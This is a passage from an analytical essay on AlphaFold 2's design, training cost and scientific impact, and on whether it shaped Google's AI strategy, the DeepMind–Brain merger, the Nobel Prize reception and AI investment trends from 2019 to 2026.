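A second part of the network, the structure module, builds the shape. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece that can move and turn freely, and starts with all the pieces at the same point. It then moves them step by step, and can temporarily break the chain to adjust distant parts separately. Smaller networks add the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone. The whole system then runs again with its output as input, for four passes in total. It finds roughly the right shape for some proteins within a few layers, but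 for ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, it kept rearranging the parts through nearly the full depth of the network.

AlphaFold 2 also estimates how accurate its prediction is for each amino acid, so biologists know which parts to rely on. On the newer structures, the correlation between estimated and true accuracy was 0.76. Accuracy falls sharply when its search finds fewer than about 30 related sequences, and the system is much weaker on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other proteins.

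DeepMind first trained the system on structures from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental results. It then used the trained model to predict about 356,000 structures that nobody had determined, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new model from scratch on a mixture of these and the experimental structures. Predictions made up three-quarters of the new model's training examples.

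AlphaFold 2 shares two important features with language models. The first is attention, which researchers began using for machine translation in 2014 and which the Transformer relies on throughout. The second is a part of its training in which DeepMind hid some letters of the alignment and had the network fill them in, as Google did with words in sentences to train its 2018 language model BERT. The rest of the design was specific to proteins, including the triangles, the moving pieces and the method of scoring a shape from many angles, and so were the data. When the team reran the 2020 test without two of the sequence databases, the average GDT fell by 6.1 points.

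In this case techniques moved from language to proteins. Jumper and colleagues write that the success of attention in language processing encouraged researchers to try it on protein sequences. Someone training a chatbot in 2021 could have learned from DeepMind's method of training a model on its own predictions, but image recognition researchers had already used that idea. AlphaFold 2's triangle updates, which were designed for protein geometry, would not have helped with a chatbot.

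### What the training cost

Jumper and colleagues do not give a figure for training compute, but it can be estimated from their description of the training. The model ran on 128 cores of TPU v3, a chip Google designed for neural networks, for about a week, followed by about four days of further training on longer stretches of protein. A TPU v3 chip has two cores, so 128 cores are 64 chips, and anyone who reads the 128 as chips will get an answer twice too large. Each chip can do at most about 1.23 × 10^14 operations a second, and 11 days is 950,400 seconds:

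64 × 1.23 × 10^14 × 950,400 ≈ 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP

This is an upper limit for one run, because chips rarely reach their top speed. At 40 per cent of top speed, a reasonable guess, the run would have used about 3 × 10^21 operations. OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model that preceded ChatGPT, in May 2020, the month that year's CASP competition began. OpenAI has never published a compute figure for GPT-4, so the table gives a rough outside estimate.

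| Model | Year | Training compute in FLOP | Compared with AlphaFold 2 at top speed | Compared with AlphaFold 2 at 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, one run | 2020 | 3 × 10^21 to 7.5 × 10^21 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | about 42 times | about 100 times |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 | about 2,700 times | about 6,700 times |

So Aguirre's figure of a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute is too low for AlphaFold 2, though he is right that it was tiny by comparison. Google then rented out TPU v3 chips for about $2 an hour each. At that price, the 11 days of training would have cost an outside customer about $34,000. Dubach's estimate of less than $1 million seems right for the final run.

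The estimate leaves out some of the training. DeepMind trained five versions of the model, plus a preliminary one that made the extra training data. Even if all six had needed a full run at top speed, the total would be about 4.5 × 10^22 operations, or a seventh of GPT-3's. The estimate also leaves out the first AlphaFold, the failed designs during the bad year, and the salaries of several dozen people over about four years, which must have cost far more than the chips. The GPT-3 figure leaves out failed experiments too.

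Running the finished model probably took many times more computing than training it, and possibly as much as training GPT-3. Jumper and colleagues report that one model took about 1.1 minutes to predict a protein of 384 amino acids on an Nvidia V100, which has about the same top speed as the TPU v3 chips used for training. At one minute each, a single chip would take about 380 years to predict the 200 million structures that DeepMind later published for free at Google's expense. Training took 64 chips 11 days, or about two chip-years. DeepMind may have used faster methods for most of the predictions, but probably not fast enough to close this gap.

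### The free database and Isomorphic Labs

DeepMind published the method and code in July 2021. Hassabis said the company had promised "broad, free access to the scientific community" and that this was the first step (Fortune, 2021). Later that month, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public research centre near Cambridge, opened a database with predictions for nearly all human proteins and those of 20 other species. A year later, the database held over 200 million structures, covering almost every protein known to science.

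According to Clubic's *Le mea culpa du Prix Nobel de l'IA*, Hassabis decided to compute the structures in advance and publish them. DeepMind could instead have run a service that predicted structures from sequences researchers sent in. The published database let biologists look up a structure without any knowledge of machine learning. The number of usable structures is smaller than the total, though. Kahn puts the share of high-confidence predictions at about 36 per cent for human proteins and about 73 per cent for the bacterium *E. coli*.

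Scientific American reported in August 2026 that the decision caused friction inside Google, where AlphaFold brought prestige but little direct revenue. The claim is a single second-hand sentence, and it is unclear who objected or when. The complaint would make sense, since drug companies would have paid for these predictions. If the report is accurate, at least some people at Google did not think the prestige was worth the lost income, which counts against the argument that scientific prestige easily turns into money.

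Google did try to earn money from the same research. In November 2021 Alphabet announced Isomorphic Labs, a company that would use AI to discover drugs, with Hassabis as its chief executive alongside his job at DeepMind. Outside investors came in only later. Isomorphic was a new pharmaceutical business with its own customers, and its funding paid for chemistry and models of molecules. DeepMind also put more restrictions on AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, than on its predecessor. Academics can use it for free, but Kahn reports that companies other than Google and Isomorphic cannot use the software.

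### What AlphaFold did for science

The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy for governments, has made the most thorough attempt to measure AlphaFold's effect on research. Google DeepMind (2025) calls the analysis "independent". The researchers did control the method and conclusions, but Google DeepMind helped fund the work.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, traced the work that cited three papers about AlphaFold 2, both directly and through other papers. Their data cover about 5 million publications, clinical articles, patents and protein structures. They compared work that built on AlphaFold 2 with ordinary structural biology. Because new papers that cite a famous method tend to do well, they also compared it with work that built on other leading advances of the same period, some using AI and some not. They also matched researchers who had similar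 records before they took up AlphaFold.

Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45 to 49 per cent more experimental protein structures than the ordinary group, which is a higher rate than for those who built on the other advances. Their structures also tended to be less like known ones. This was the study's most interesting result, because it suggests that predictions encouraged laboratory work where one might have expected them to replace it. Papers, researchers and laboratories linked to AlphaFold 2 were 22.6 to 34.2 per cent more likely to have a patent cite them, but the other advances did about as well. The remaining results were mixed:

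| Measure, compared with ordinary structural biology | Papers | Individual researchers | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of publications | Not applicable | 2.5 per cent more | 5.1 per cent more, weak evidence |
| Citations by other papers | 28.9 per cent more | 8 per cent more | 10.4 per cent more |
| Likelihood of disease-related research | No gain | 9.3 per cent higher | 5.0 per cent higher |
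| Citations in clinical articles | About twice as likely | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| Citations of the resulting patents by later patents | Almost twice as likely | No significant gain | No significant gain |

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they cannot establish causation. Better laboratories may have taken up AlphaFold sooner, and matching on past records removes only part of that difference. A citation also shows that a researcher knew of AlphaFold 2, but not that they used it much. Some of the totals are uncertain too, since the summary counts 550,000 publications linked to AlphaFold 2, while the main text gives nearly 41,000 direct and 640,000 indirect ones.

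In a separate commentary, the Innovation Growth Lab suggests that five years may be too short for applications to appear, and that predicting structures is only a small part of developing a drug. The study therefore supports the view that AlphaFold 2 was very useful to biologists, but its value to patients remains an open question. On several measures AlphaFold 2 did no better than advances that used no AI, so it doesn't give investors strong evidence that AI is a uniquely productive way to do science, let alone that a larger chatbot would be.

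### Whether AlphaFold affected the race in these years

DeepMind's published accounts show that its revenue rose from £266 million in 2019 to £826 million in 2020, when it made its first profit. Nearly all of this revenue came from other Alphabet companies, which paid DeepMind for research. The AlphaFold 2 result cannot explain most of the rise, because CASP announced it on 30 November 2020, a month before the financial year ended. Revenue rose again in 2021, to about £1.3 billion, and AlphaFold may have helped then. The accounts are weak evidence for or against an effect from AlphaFold, because they do not divide revenue by project and what one part of Alphabet pays another is partly an accounting decision.

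Rivals had committed to scaling before anyone outside CASP knew how well AlphaFold 2 had done. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In January 2020 OpenAI published its analysis of how language models improve with more compute, and it published GPT-3 a few months later. DeepMind was also working on language models, and in December 2021 it described Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Hassabis said that DeepMind had held back its language systems because it did not think they were ready for the public. AlphaFold may have made Google more patient with DeepMind, but GPT-3 is a more obvious reason for building Gopher.

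The clearest competitive response to AlphaFold was in protein prediction. Baker's group published RoseTTAFold, a similar though less accurate system, on the same day in July 2021 as DeepMind's paper. In 2022 researchers at Meta released ESMFold, which used a language model trained on protein sequences and did not need an alignment. Both were narrow models. RoseTTAFold suggests that a university group could have got close to AlphaFold 2 within a few years without DeepMind. But Baker's team already knew roughly what DeepMind had done, and might have taken much longer without that example.

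The argument that AlphaFold drained talent from general-purpose AI has a little support. The 2021 paper has 34 authors, all but one of them at DeepMind. They include Silver and Oriol Vinyals, who led DeepMind's work on the computer game StarCraft and could have spent the time on general-purpose models. But an author list does not show how much time each person gave, and senior researchers often contribute only advice. The biologists and chemists DeepMind hired for the project would probably not have worked on language models anyway.

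AlphaGo seems to have had more effect on governments than AlphaFold did. Two days after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in Seoul ended, South Korea announced that it would invest about 1 trillion won (then about $860 million) in AI over five years. In July 2017 China published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the New York Times that Lee's defeat had been a kind of "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

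This evidence is stronger than a coincidence of dates because it comes from people who were involved, but it does not show that China would have had no plan without AlphaGo. The Chinese government had already issued a smaller AI programme in May 2016, which officials had probably begun drafting before the match, and the White House published its own AI strategy that October. AlphaGo may have made China's plan earlier or more ambitious. The evidence from South Korea is stronger, although the government could have held back a planned announcement until a week when the country was thinking about AI.

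AlphaFold has no well-known equivalent of the two professors. The United States passed a law creating a national AI initiative on 1 January 2021, a month after the CASP announcement, but Congress had been considering the bill since March 2020. The difference from AlphaGo probably has more to do with audience and timing than with scientific importance. Tens of millions of people in East Asia watched AlphaGo beat a national hero at a game they knew. AlphaFold 2 beat other research groups at a task few people had heard of, during a pandemic, when most large countries already had an AI strategy.

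## 2022 to 2023: ChatGPT and the merger of Google's AI laboratories

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two years to the day after the CASP organisers announced AlphaFold 2's result. After AlphaFold 2, Google had let DeepMind continue at its own pace and release its predictions for free. But within five months of ChatGPT's release, Google had moved employees onto AI products, rushed out its own chatbot and merged its two main AI laboratories.

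Google already had the technology. According to 94040's *Google*, a newsletter article by a former Google employee, the company showed a second version of its chatbot LaMDA at its developer conference in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT. Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, said Google held it back mainly to protect its reputation. LaMDA's answers fell far below the standard people expected of Google Search, and executives worried about embarrassing or dangerous replies. They also doubted that anyone would want a chatbot that often made things up. Prestige can therefore slow a company as well as speed it up, though the reputation Google was protecting came from its search engine and had little to do with its science.

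### The "code red"

The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (2023) reports that in December 2022 someone in Google's management declared a "code red" and told employees to shift time and resources to AI projects, and that Google set up a faster review process to release AI products sooner. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had stepped back in 2019, but they met executives to discuss AI strategy, according to Business Insider's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* (2023).

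Later articles often credit the code red to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, as Goldman (2025) does in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*. Search Engine Journal's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Talks Bard & The Future Of Search* quotes Pichai as saying "did I issue a code red? No", though he accepted that people had probably sent emails using the phrase. He also confirmed that he was pressing teams to move urgently on large language models.

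Google was worried about search, which funded most of the company's work. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) relayed a New York Times report that the company feared people would ask ChatGPT questions instead of searching Google. The following April, Fortune (2023) reported that Samsung was considering replacing Google with Microsoft's Bing as the default search engine on its phones. Microsoft had just rebuilt Bing with OpenAI's technology. Samsung's contract was worth about $3 billion a year to Google, more than DeepMind's entire revenue in 2021. Google would have responded to a threat of that size even if it had never worked on proteins.

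Pichai's remarks at the end of March 2023 fit the definition of a race fairly well. He compared Bard, the chatbot Google had released that month, to a "souped-up Civic" competing against more powerful cars, and said Google would soon move it to a stronger model, PaLM. Nearly 2,000 technology leaders and researchers had just signed an open letter asking companies to pause developing powerful AI systems for at least six months. Pichai thought the warning was worth hearing but would not commit to slowing down.

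Sundar Pichai had declared Google an "AI-first" company in 2016, soon after he became chief executive and two years before the first AlphaFold entered CASP. He had also spent heavily on AI researchers, whose work improved Google Translate and Google Photos. Google had therefore already decided to invest in AI before ChatGPT, but ChatGPT changed how fast it released AI and how much of the company worked on it.

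### Why Google merged the laboratories

Before April 2023, Google had two large AI laboratories. DeepMind, in London, worked on long-term problems in science and mathematics, and Alphabet counted it among its "other bets", the businesses run separately from Google. Google Brain, in California, was part of Google Research, and its researchers had produced the Transformer and much of the AI in Google's products. Both laboratories were building large language models.

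Jeff Dean, who oversaw Brain, argued for combining the two laboratories. In The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, an edited transcript of a 2026 conversation, he recalls writing in a half-page memo that it was silly to split the company's efforts. He thought the best ideas and the compute were spread over teams that hardly worked together. Brain had PaLM, while Oriol Vinyals was leading similar work at DeepMind. Dean argued that one model trained with all the available compute would beat several trained with a share each. He says the name Gemini, Latin for "twins", refers to the two laboratories. Vinyals dates the start of the project to early 2023, a few months before Google announced the merger.

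This argument about scaling did not apply to protein prediction. AlphaFold 2 took so little compute to train that a dozen teams could have trained similar models without competing for resources.

Pichai announced the merger on 20 April 2023 and, in a message Google published, gave speed as the main reason. He wrote that the pace of progress was "faster than ever before" and that one team backed by Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Hassabis would run the new unit, Google DeepMind, and lead the development of Google's most capable general AI systems. Dean became Google's chief scientist, and his first project would be a series of powerful models that handle several kinds of data. In *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain*, Alba and Love (2023) saw the merger as Google's latest attempt to keep from falling behind.

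Pichai mentioned AlphaFold once, in a list of nine achievements by the two laboratories over the previous decade. It was the only one aimed at a scientific problem. He also left health and climate research with Google Research, outside the new unit. AlphaFold stayed at DeepMind, but Pichai was clearly not assembling a science laboratory. A year later, Google's *Building for our AI future* described the merged unit as "specifically focused on creating increasingly capable and general AI systems".

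Hassabis did not mention AlphaFold in his own message to staff, which Google DeepMind (2023) published the same day. He recalled that many people thought general AI was science fiction when he and his colleagues founded DeepMind in 2010. He said it could now bring one of the greatest social, economic and scientific transformations in history, and that the merger would let the laboratories "get to that future faster". He named advancing science as one of several benefits, along with products that would improve billions of lives. His examples of the laboratories' contributions to the AI industry were deep reinforcement learning (the trial-and-error method behind AlphaGo) and the Transformer.

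Executives write messages like these to reassure and motivate employees, and do not include every reason for a decision. AlphaFold could have come up in private. But if Pichai had thought scientific success was a selling point for the merger, this was an obvious place to mention it, since many DeepMind researchers had joined for the science and might have been uneasy about working on products. Dean's reasons, given three years later when he had little need to please anyone, were also about people and compute.

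### Hassabis's slower path and his aim of building AGI

Hassabis told the Guardian in August 2025 that he would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory for longer and use it on problems such as cancer (Crouse, 2025, *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution,’*). In *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, from April 2026, the journalist Cleo Abram read him the quotation, which included doing "more things like AlphaFold", and asked what he thought had been gained and lost.

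Ideally, he said, the world's best scientists would have built AGI together, as physicists do at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and tried to understand each step before taking the next. This might have taken "maybe a decade, even a two decades longer". People could have benefited sooner, because in the meantime researchers could have built many narrow systems like AlphaFold and used them to look for cancer treatments, new materials and energy sources.

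Hassabis gave two reasons why this did not happen. The first was that language turned out to be much easier than he and others had expected. They had thought it would take one, two or three more breakthroughs, but the Transformer and some reinforcement learning were enough. The second was that OpenAI scaled up its system and released it. Google had "fairly equivalent systems at the time", he said, but its researchers were so aware of the flaws that they did not see how useful people would find the systems. The result was a "ferocious commercial pressure race", compounded by competition between the United States and China.

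Although this was not the way he had "dreamed about", Hassabis also saw benefits in it. He said that progress is faster and that the public can use AI only three to six months behind what the laboratories have. He also thought that society would adjust better to gradual change than to a sudden arrival of AGI, and that millions of users find weaknesses that a company's own testers miss.

Demis Hassabis voiced regret about the AI race in 2025. This proves little by itself, because an executive in a race has good reason to say he would rather not be in one, but he had also urged caution before the race began. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) describes Perrigo's interview with him in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. Hassabis said he would advocate "not moving fast and breaking things", and compared some people in his field to experimenters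 who do not realise they are holding dangerous material.

He has wanted to build AGI for even longer, and Perrigo calls it his life's goal. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, his co-founder Shane Legg predicted in 2010 that AGI would take about 20 years, and Hassabis thinks they are "pretty much on track". Announcing his change of role in August 2026, he wrote in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he had been working towards AGI his whole life.

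The two aims conflict less than they seem to, because the slower path also ended in AGI. Hassabis told Albergotti (2025), in *Demis Hassabis on what’s next after his Nobel Prize*, that he went into the field because of AI for science. He sees AGI as the best possible scientific instrument and narrow systems as what researchers can build in the meantime, partly with the same general methods. Aguirre, by contrast, would build the narrow tools and prevent AGI. In Hassabis's plan, AlphaFold was an early benefit of a programme that was always meant to produce general AI, so the Guardian quotation does not show that he would support preventing AGI.

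Hassabis's message of April 2023, which asked staff for "greater speed", is harder to reconcile with it. In 2026 he said the careful route would have been better. One explanation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which someone who wants everyone to go slower still has no reason to slow down alone. Hassabis said something similar to Abram when he called himself a pragmatic engineer who has to deal with the world as he finds it. A less generous explanation is that he wanted AGI enough to accept a race to build it. Perrigo points out that only a few companies have the computing power AGI would need, which gives Google leverage over him. The evidence fits both explanations. In June 2026, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he was still warning of a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories.

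His account supports the argument that the race takes resources away from science, since he ran the laboratory and says it would otherwise have done more work like AlphaFold. But he named no project that Google cancelled, and he told Abram that he was still building such systems.

### Two cases at Meta

Meta, by comparison, joined the same race without a scientific success as famous as AlphaFold. On 15 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT, it released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, textbooks and reference works. Galactica could summarise research, answer technical questions and draft articles. According to press reports at the time, users quickly got it to produce confident, well-formatted nonsense, and Meta took down the public demonstration after three days.

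ChatGPT also made things up, but people used it anyway. They tried it on poems, emails and homework, where mistakes often do little harm. Meta had presented Galactica as a tool for scientists, who cannot use a reference they have to check from scratch, so its scientific purpose probably hurt it. The episode is weak evidence of what a successful science model would have done for Meta, but it shows that a large company could release a language model for science in the same month as ChatGPT without setting off a rush.

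The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Meta had disbanded the protein research team that built ESMFold, about a dozen people, as it turned towards AI that could make money. Former members founded a company, EvolutionaryScale, to keep building language models of proteins. Meta was laying off thousands of employees in spring 2023, so general cost-cutting may explain the closure just as well as competition over chatbots does.

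If Meta closed the team because of competition, it lost a science project without moving the researchers to general-purpose AI, since they went on working on proteins elsewhere. Closing such a small team would not have saved enough money to fund much general-purpose work either. Meta had released Llama, its own family of language models, in February 2023. It entered the race and dropped its best-known biology project within the same few months, which suggests it did not think it needed scientific prestige to compete. Google's laboratory had far more of that prestige, though, and might have been less willing to give it up.

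### Whether AlphaFold made the merged laboratory stronger

AlphaFold could have affected the race without anyone mentioning it in 2023. DeepMind had cost Google a great deal of money and had produced few products. If AlphaFold's fame led Google's executives to keep funding DeepMind and good researchers to stay, it was part of the reason DeepMind was strong when it merged with Brain. AlphaFold would then have contributed indirectly to Gemini, even though no protein research went into it.

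The second half of this argument is sound. The merged laboratory did become a strong competitor, and by December 2025 Gemini was doing well enough for Sam Altman to declare a code red at OpenAI, as Goldman reported. A stronger Google probably also made its rivals work harder. In Tullock's contest, suppose each unit that Google spends counts for *a* units of its rival's spending. Each of them then spends

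V × a/(1 + a)²

With a prize of 100 and *a* at 0.5, each side spends 22.2. If Google catches up and *a* rises to 1, each spends 25. If Google pulls ahead and *a* reaches 2, spending falls back to 22.2, because each side gains less from an extra unit of spending when the contest is uneven. Google was behind in 2023, so anything that made it more effective would have moved the contest towards an even match, where both sides spend the most.

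There is much less evidence for the first half, that AlphaFold kept DeepMind strong. The best evidence is that Pichai put Hassabis in charge of a unit that included Jeff Dean's old team, even though Dean had been at Google since 1999 and was one of the most admired engineers in the company. AlphaFold can only have helped Hassabis's reputation with the executives who made that choice, though the Nobel Prize was still 18 months away. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis explained the appointment, and there is another possible reason for it. The newsletter 94040 quotes a Wired article in which a former senior engineer says that Dean "let people do their thing", while DeepMind under Hassabis was like an army under one general. Google was in a hurry to build one very large model, so it may have preferred Hassabis's way of running a lab.

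AlphaFold did not protect DeepMind's independence either. Google had supported the laboratory for more than six years before AlphaFold 2 won CASP, while its best-known successes were in games, so that support did not depend on biology. Less than three years after the win, Alphabet merged DeepMind with Google Brain. Silicon UK's *Alphabet To Merge AI Units Deepmind And Google Brain* described the merger as the possible end of DeepMind's time as an independent unit among Alphabet's other bets. Any bargaining power DeepMind gained from its fame was not enough to keep it separate from Google's products once search was under threat.

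AlphaFold may have attracted researchers who later worked on Gemini, but Gemini's leaders were not among them. Dean, Vinyals, Koray Kavukcuoglu and Noam Shazeer, who took part in the 2026 conversation, had all arrived at Google or DeepMind before the AlphaFold project began. Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, first joined Google in 2000. Dean recruited Vinyals, who later contributed to AlphaFold 2, to Google Brain in about 2012, and Kavukcuoglu was at DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014. The pattern might be different among the hundreds of less senior people on Gemini, but Google has not published a list of them with their reasons for joining.

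DeepMind's system of scientific credit helped it recruit scientists, but may even have made it worse at building large language models in 2022. A former researcher there, whose early 2023 interview 94040 quotes, said it hired mostly from universities and promoted people for being first or last author on a paper. That encouraged speculative projects for two or three people, since only two could get the credit. A project with 50 people was "unheard of" until work on language models required it. OpenAI hired strong engineers who had often never published, and put large groups of them on one system. AlphaFold 2 was an exception to DeepMind's preference for small teams, and DeepMind may have learned something from it about running a large one.

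After the merger, science and Gemini competed for resources less than one might expect. Hassabis told Albergotti that Google's own TPU chips were best for training very large models with settled designs, while the science teams relied heavily on Nvidia's more general-purpose GPUs because they were still experimenting with designs. He also expected deep scientific problems to keep needing specialised systems until general models became "truly, fully general". Attention was scarcer than chips, and in April 2025 he told Perrigo that Anthropic focused mostly on coding, "whereas, we've been doing more science things".

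On the public evidence, Google would almost certainly have merged the laboratories and built Gemini without AlphaFold, because its reasons were the threat to search and the waste of running two programmes. AlphaFold may well have made Hassabis likelier to lead the merged laboratory. If so, its effect on the race could have gone either way, because Hassabis was a proven leader but wanted to spend more of his laboratory's time on science than his rivals did. Google's internal budget discussions from 2020 to 2023 and Dean's memo, which he said in 2026 Google should probably release, would help to settle how much AlphaFold mattered.

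## 2024 to 2026: the Nobel Prize and where investors put their money

On 9 October 2024, a year and a half after Google merged its laboratories, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on proteins. David Baker, whose team had come second to AlphaFold 2 at CASP, received half for designing new proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the other half for predicting the shapes of existing ones. The full prize was 11 million Swedish kronor, or about $1 million, which was too little to affect competition at the AI frontier directly, so any effect had to come through prestige.

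In *They cracked the code for proteins' amazing structures* (2024), the academy gave only biological reasons for the prize and did not mention chatbots. Researchers had tried to predict protein structures since the 1970s, and by 2024 more than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold 2, some of them to study antibiotic resistance or enzymes that break down plastic.

The physics prize, announced a day earlier, was closer to the technology of the AI race because it recognized John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton's early work on neural networks, which both AlphaFold and large language models use. Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Coulter (2024), in *Google's Nobel prize winners stir debate over AI research*, quotes him worrying at his press conference about AI "getting out of control and taking over".

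### What people said the prize proved

Hassabis drew a broader conclusion than the academy did. He said in Google DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis & John Jumper awarded Nobel Prize in Chemistry* (2024) that he hoped people would look back on AlphaFold as the "first proof point" of AI's potential to speed up scientific discovery. Jumper called it a "key demonstration" that AI will make science faster. At the press conference, according to Fortune (2024), Jumper said that the prize represented the promise of computational biology. That narrower claim is easier to defend, because most of science lacks the plentiful data and clear test that protein prediction offered.

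Sundar Pichai came closest to using the prize to sell Gemini. On Alphabet's quarterly call with investors later that month, Pichai (2024) said the prize "underscores the incredible talent we have" and showed how important Google's research was to the "modern AI revolution". He then credited Google's research teams with Gemini's capabilities. These remarks are an example of the prestige channel, but they took up only a few sentences of a long speech in which he named AlphaFold once and Gemini more than ten times. Most of his evidence was about customers. Google Cloud's revenue had grown 35 per cent in a year to $11.4 billion, and other companies' software was calling on Gemini nearly 14 times as often as six months before.

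Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI developers buy, also claimed some of the credit. Caulfield's *AI Pioneers Win Nobel Prizes for Physics and Chemistry*, on the company's blog, described the two prizes as honouring "GPU-powered breakthroughs". DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on Google's own TPUs, although many biologists run it on Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia was advertising hardware that frontier developers buy in far larger quantities than biologists do.

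Journalists and academics were less sure what the prize showed about Google. Metz, Lohr and McCabe (2024) wrote in *Cautious Optimism* that the prize gave "considerable prestige" to the company's pursuit of big ideas. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Coulter that much of Big Tech was "pushing chatbots or putting ads all over the internet". Giansiracusa concluded that governments should spend more on research, nearly the opposite of the conclusion Pichai wanted investors to draw.

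Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told Coulter that the Nobel committee "doesn't want to miss out on this AI stuff". She was talking mainly about Hinton's prize, but if she is right, the AI boom had some influence on the Nobel Prizes. AlphaFold needed the boom's help less than most work would have, since it had already won the Breakthrough Prize and the Lasker Award, two of the most prestigious prizes in the life sciences. Experts learned little from the Nobel, so any new effect on investors would have been on those who had not been following biology.

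### The money, year by year

Nobody publishes a yearly total of investment in general-purpose developers alone. The closest substitute is the total for private investment in all AI companies in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). This total includes OpenAI and Anthropic, but also companies that make robots or marketing software. It leaves out whatever Google spends on Gemini from its own profits.

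Capital spending, the money companies spend on buildings and equipment, measures part of Google's effort. The technology blog Platformonomics compiles it from company accounts every year. The series below combines the 2021 to 2025 editions of *Follow the CAPEX* with the latest, *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. Early editions covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and later ones added Meta. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

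| Year | Event | Private investment in all AI companies | Capital spending of Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Capital spending with Meta | Private investment in AI drug discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | | 58.2 | 73.5 | | about 3 |
| 2020 | AlphaFold 2 wins CASP (30 November) | 73.8 | 97 | | 13.8 |
| 2021 | | 145.4 | 124 | | no comparable figure |
| 2022 | ChatGPT (30 November) | 113.0 | 127 | | no comparable figure |
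| 2023 | | 104.3 | 127 | 155 | no comparable figure |
| 2024 | Nobel Prize (9 October) | 151.5 | 212 | 251 | no comparable figure |
| 2025 | | 344.7 | 344 | 416 | 15.4 |
| 2026 | | no full-year figure yet | 520 planned in February | 645 planned in February, up to 725 by June | no full-year figure yet |

The drug discovery column is the weakest. The figures for 2019 and 2020 come from Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021), which had a category for drugs, cancer and molecules. The 2025 figure is the sum of the 2026 report's separate categories for pharmaceuticals ($10.6 billion) and biotechnology ($4.8 billion). There is no series for AI-for-science companies in general, such as those that look for new materials.

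Published totals for capital spending also differ. For the same four companies in 2025, Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) gives $359 billion, a Financial Times count gives $410 billion and Platformonomics gives $416 billion. Platformonomics includes servers that the companies acquire on finance leases, a form of borrowing. Epoch AI points out that the companies' own definitions differ, since Microsoft includes some leases while Alphabet counts only cash. The four companies plan to spend up to $725 billion in 2026, according to Goldman Sachs figures cited by investingLive (2026). That is twice the lowest total for 2025 and 74 per cent above the highest.

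The text of the AI Index puts Google's 2025 spending at more than $150 billion, which is probably wrong. Platformonomics reports that Google spent $91.5 billion that year and planned to spend $180 billion in 2026, so the AI Index figure may be a forecast.

### Where the series bends

Private investment in AI doubled in 2021, the year after AlphaFold 2 won CASP. The timing is weak evidence that AlphaFold caused the increase, because venture capital of every kind boomed in 2021, when interest rates were close to zero. AI investment then fell by 22 per cent in 2022 as rates rose, although AlphaFold should have been helping most that year, when DeepMind expanded its free database to 200 million protein structures.

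AI investment fell again in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT, but investors were moving money towards chatbots while they cut back on other kinds of AI. The AI Index's 2024 edition found that funding for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and the like, grew almost eightfold in 2023 to about $25 billion. By 2025 generative AI had attracted $170.9 billion, about half of all private AI investment.

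Investment in drug discovery in 2020 was 4.5 times the 2019 figure, but AlphaFold can't explain much of that jump because its CASP result came with only one month of the year left. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, told SIEPR, the university's economic policy institute, that the pandemic was part of the reason. Drug discovery received roughly a fifth of private AI investment in 2020, while pharmaceuticals and biotechnology together received under 5 per cent in 2025. The categories changed in between, so the real fall may have been smaller. Still, investment in AI drug companies did not keep up with investment in the rest of AI in the years when AlphaFold was most famous.

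Capital spending stayed almost flat from 2021 to 2023 and rose sharply in 2024. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, moved first, raising its spending by 45 per cent in 2023, while Meta and Amazon's cloud division cut theirs. Platformonomics notes that Google took more than a year after ChatGPT and the "code red" to speed up its spending noticeably, because even a company with data centres worldwide needs time to buy chips and build. The rise starts a little earlier in quarterly figures. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* finds that spending by five companies, including Oracle, has grown by about 70 per cent a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

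Spending was already growing fast when the academy announced the Nobel Prize, and its growth rate barely changed afterwards. The four companies' total rose by 62 per cent in 2024 and 66 per cent in 2025. If it had grown by 62 per cent again in 2025, it would have reached about $407 billion instead of $416 billion. That difference of about 2 per cent is far smaller than the gaps between different counts of the same year's spending, and the prize would be only one of many possible reasons for it.

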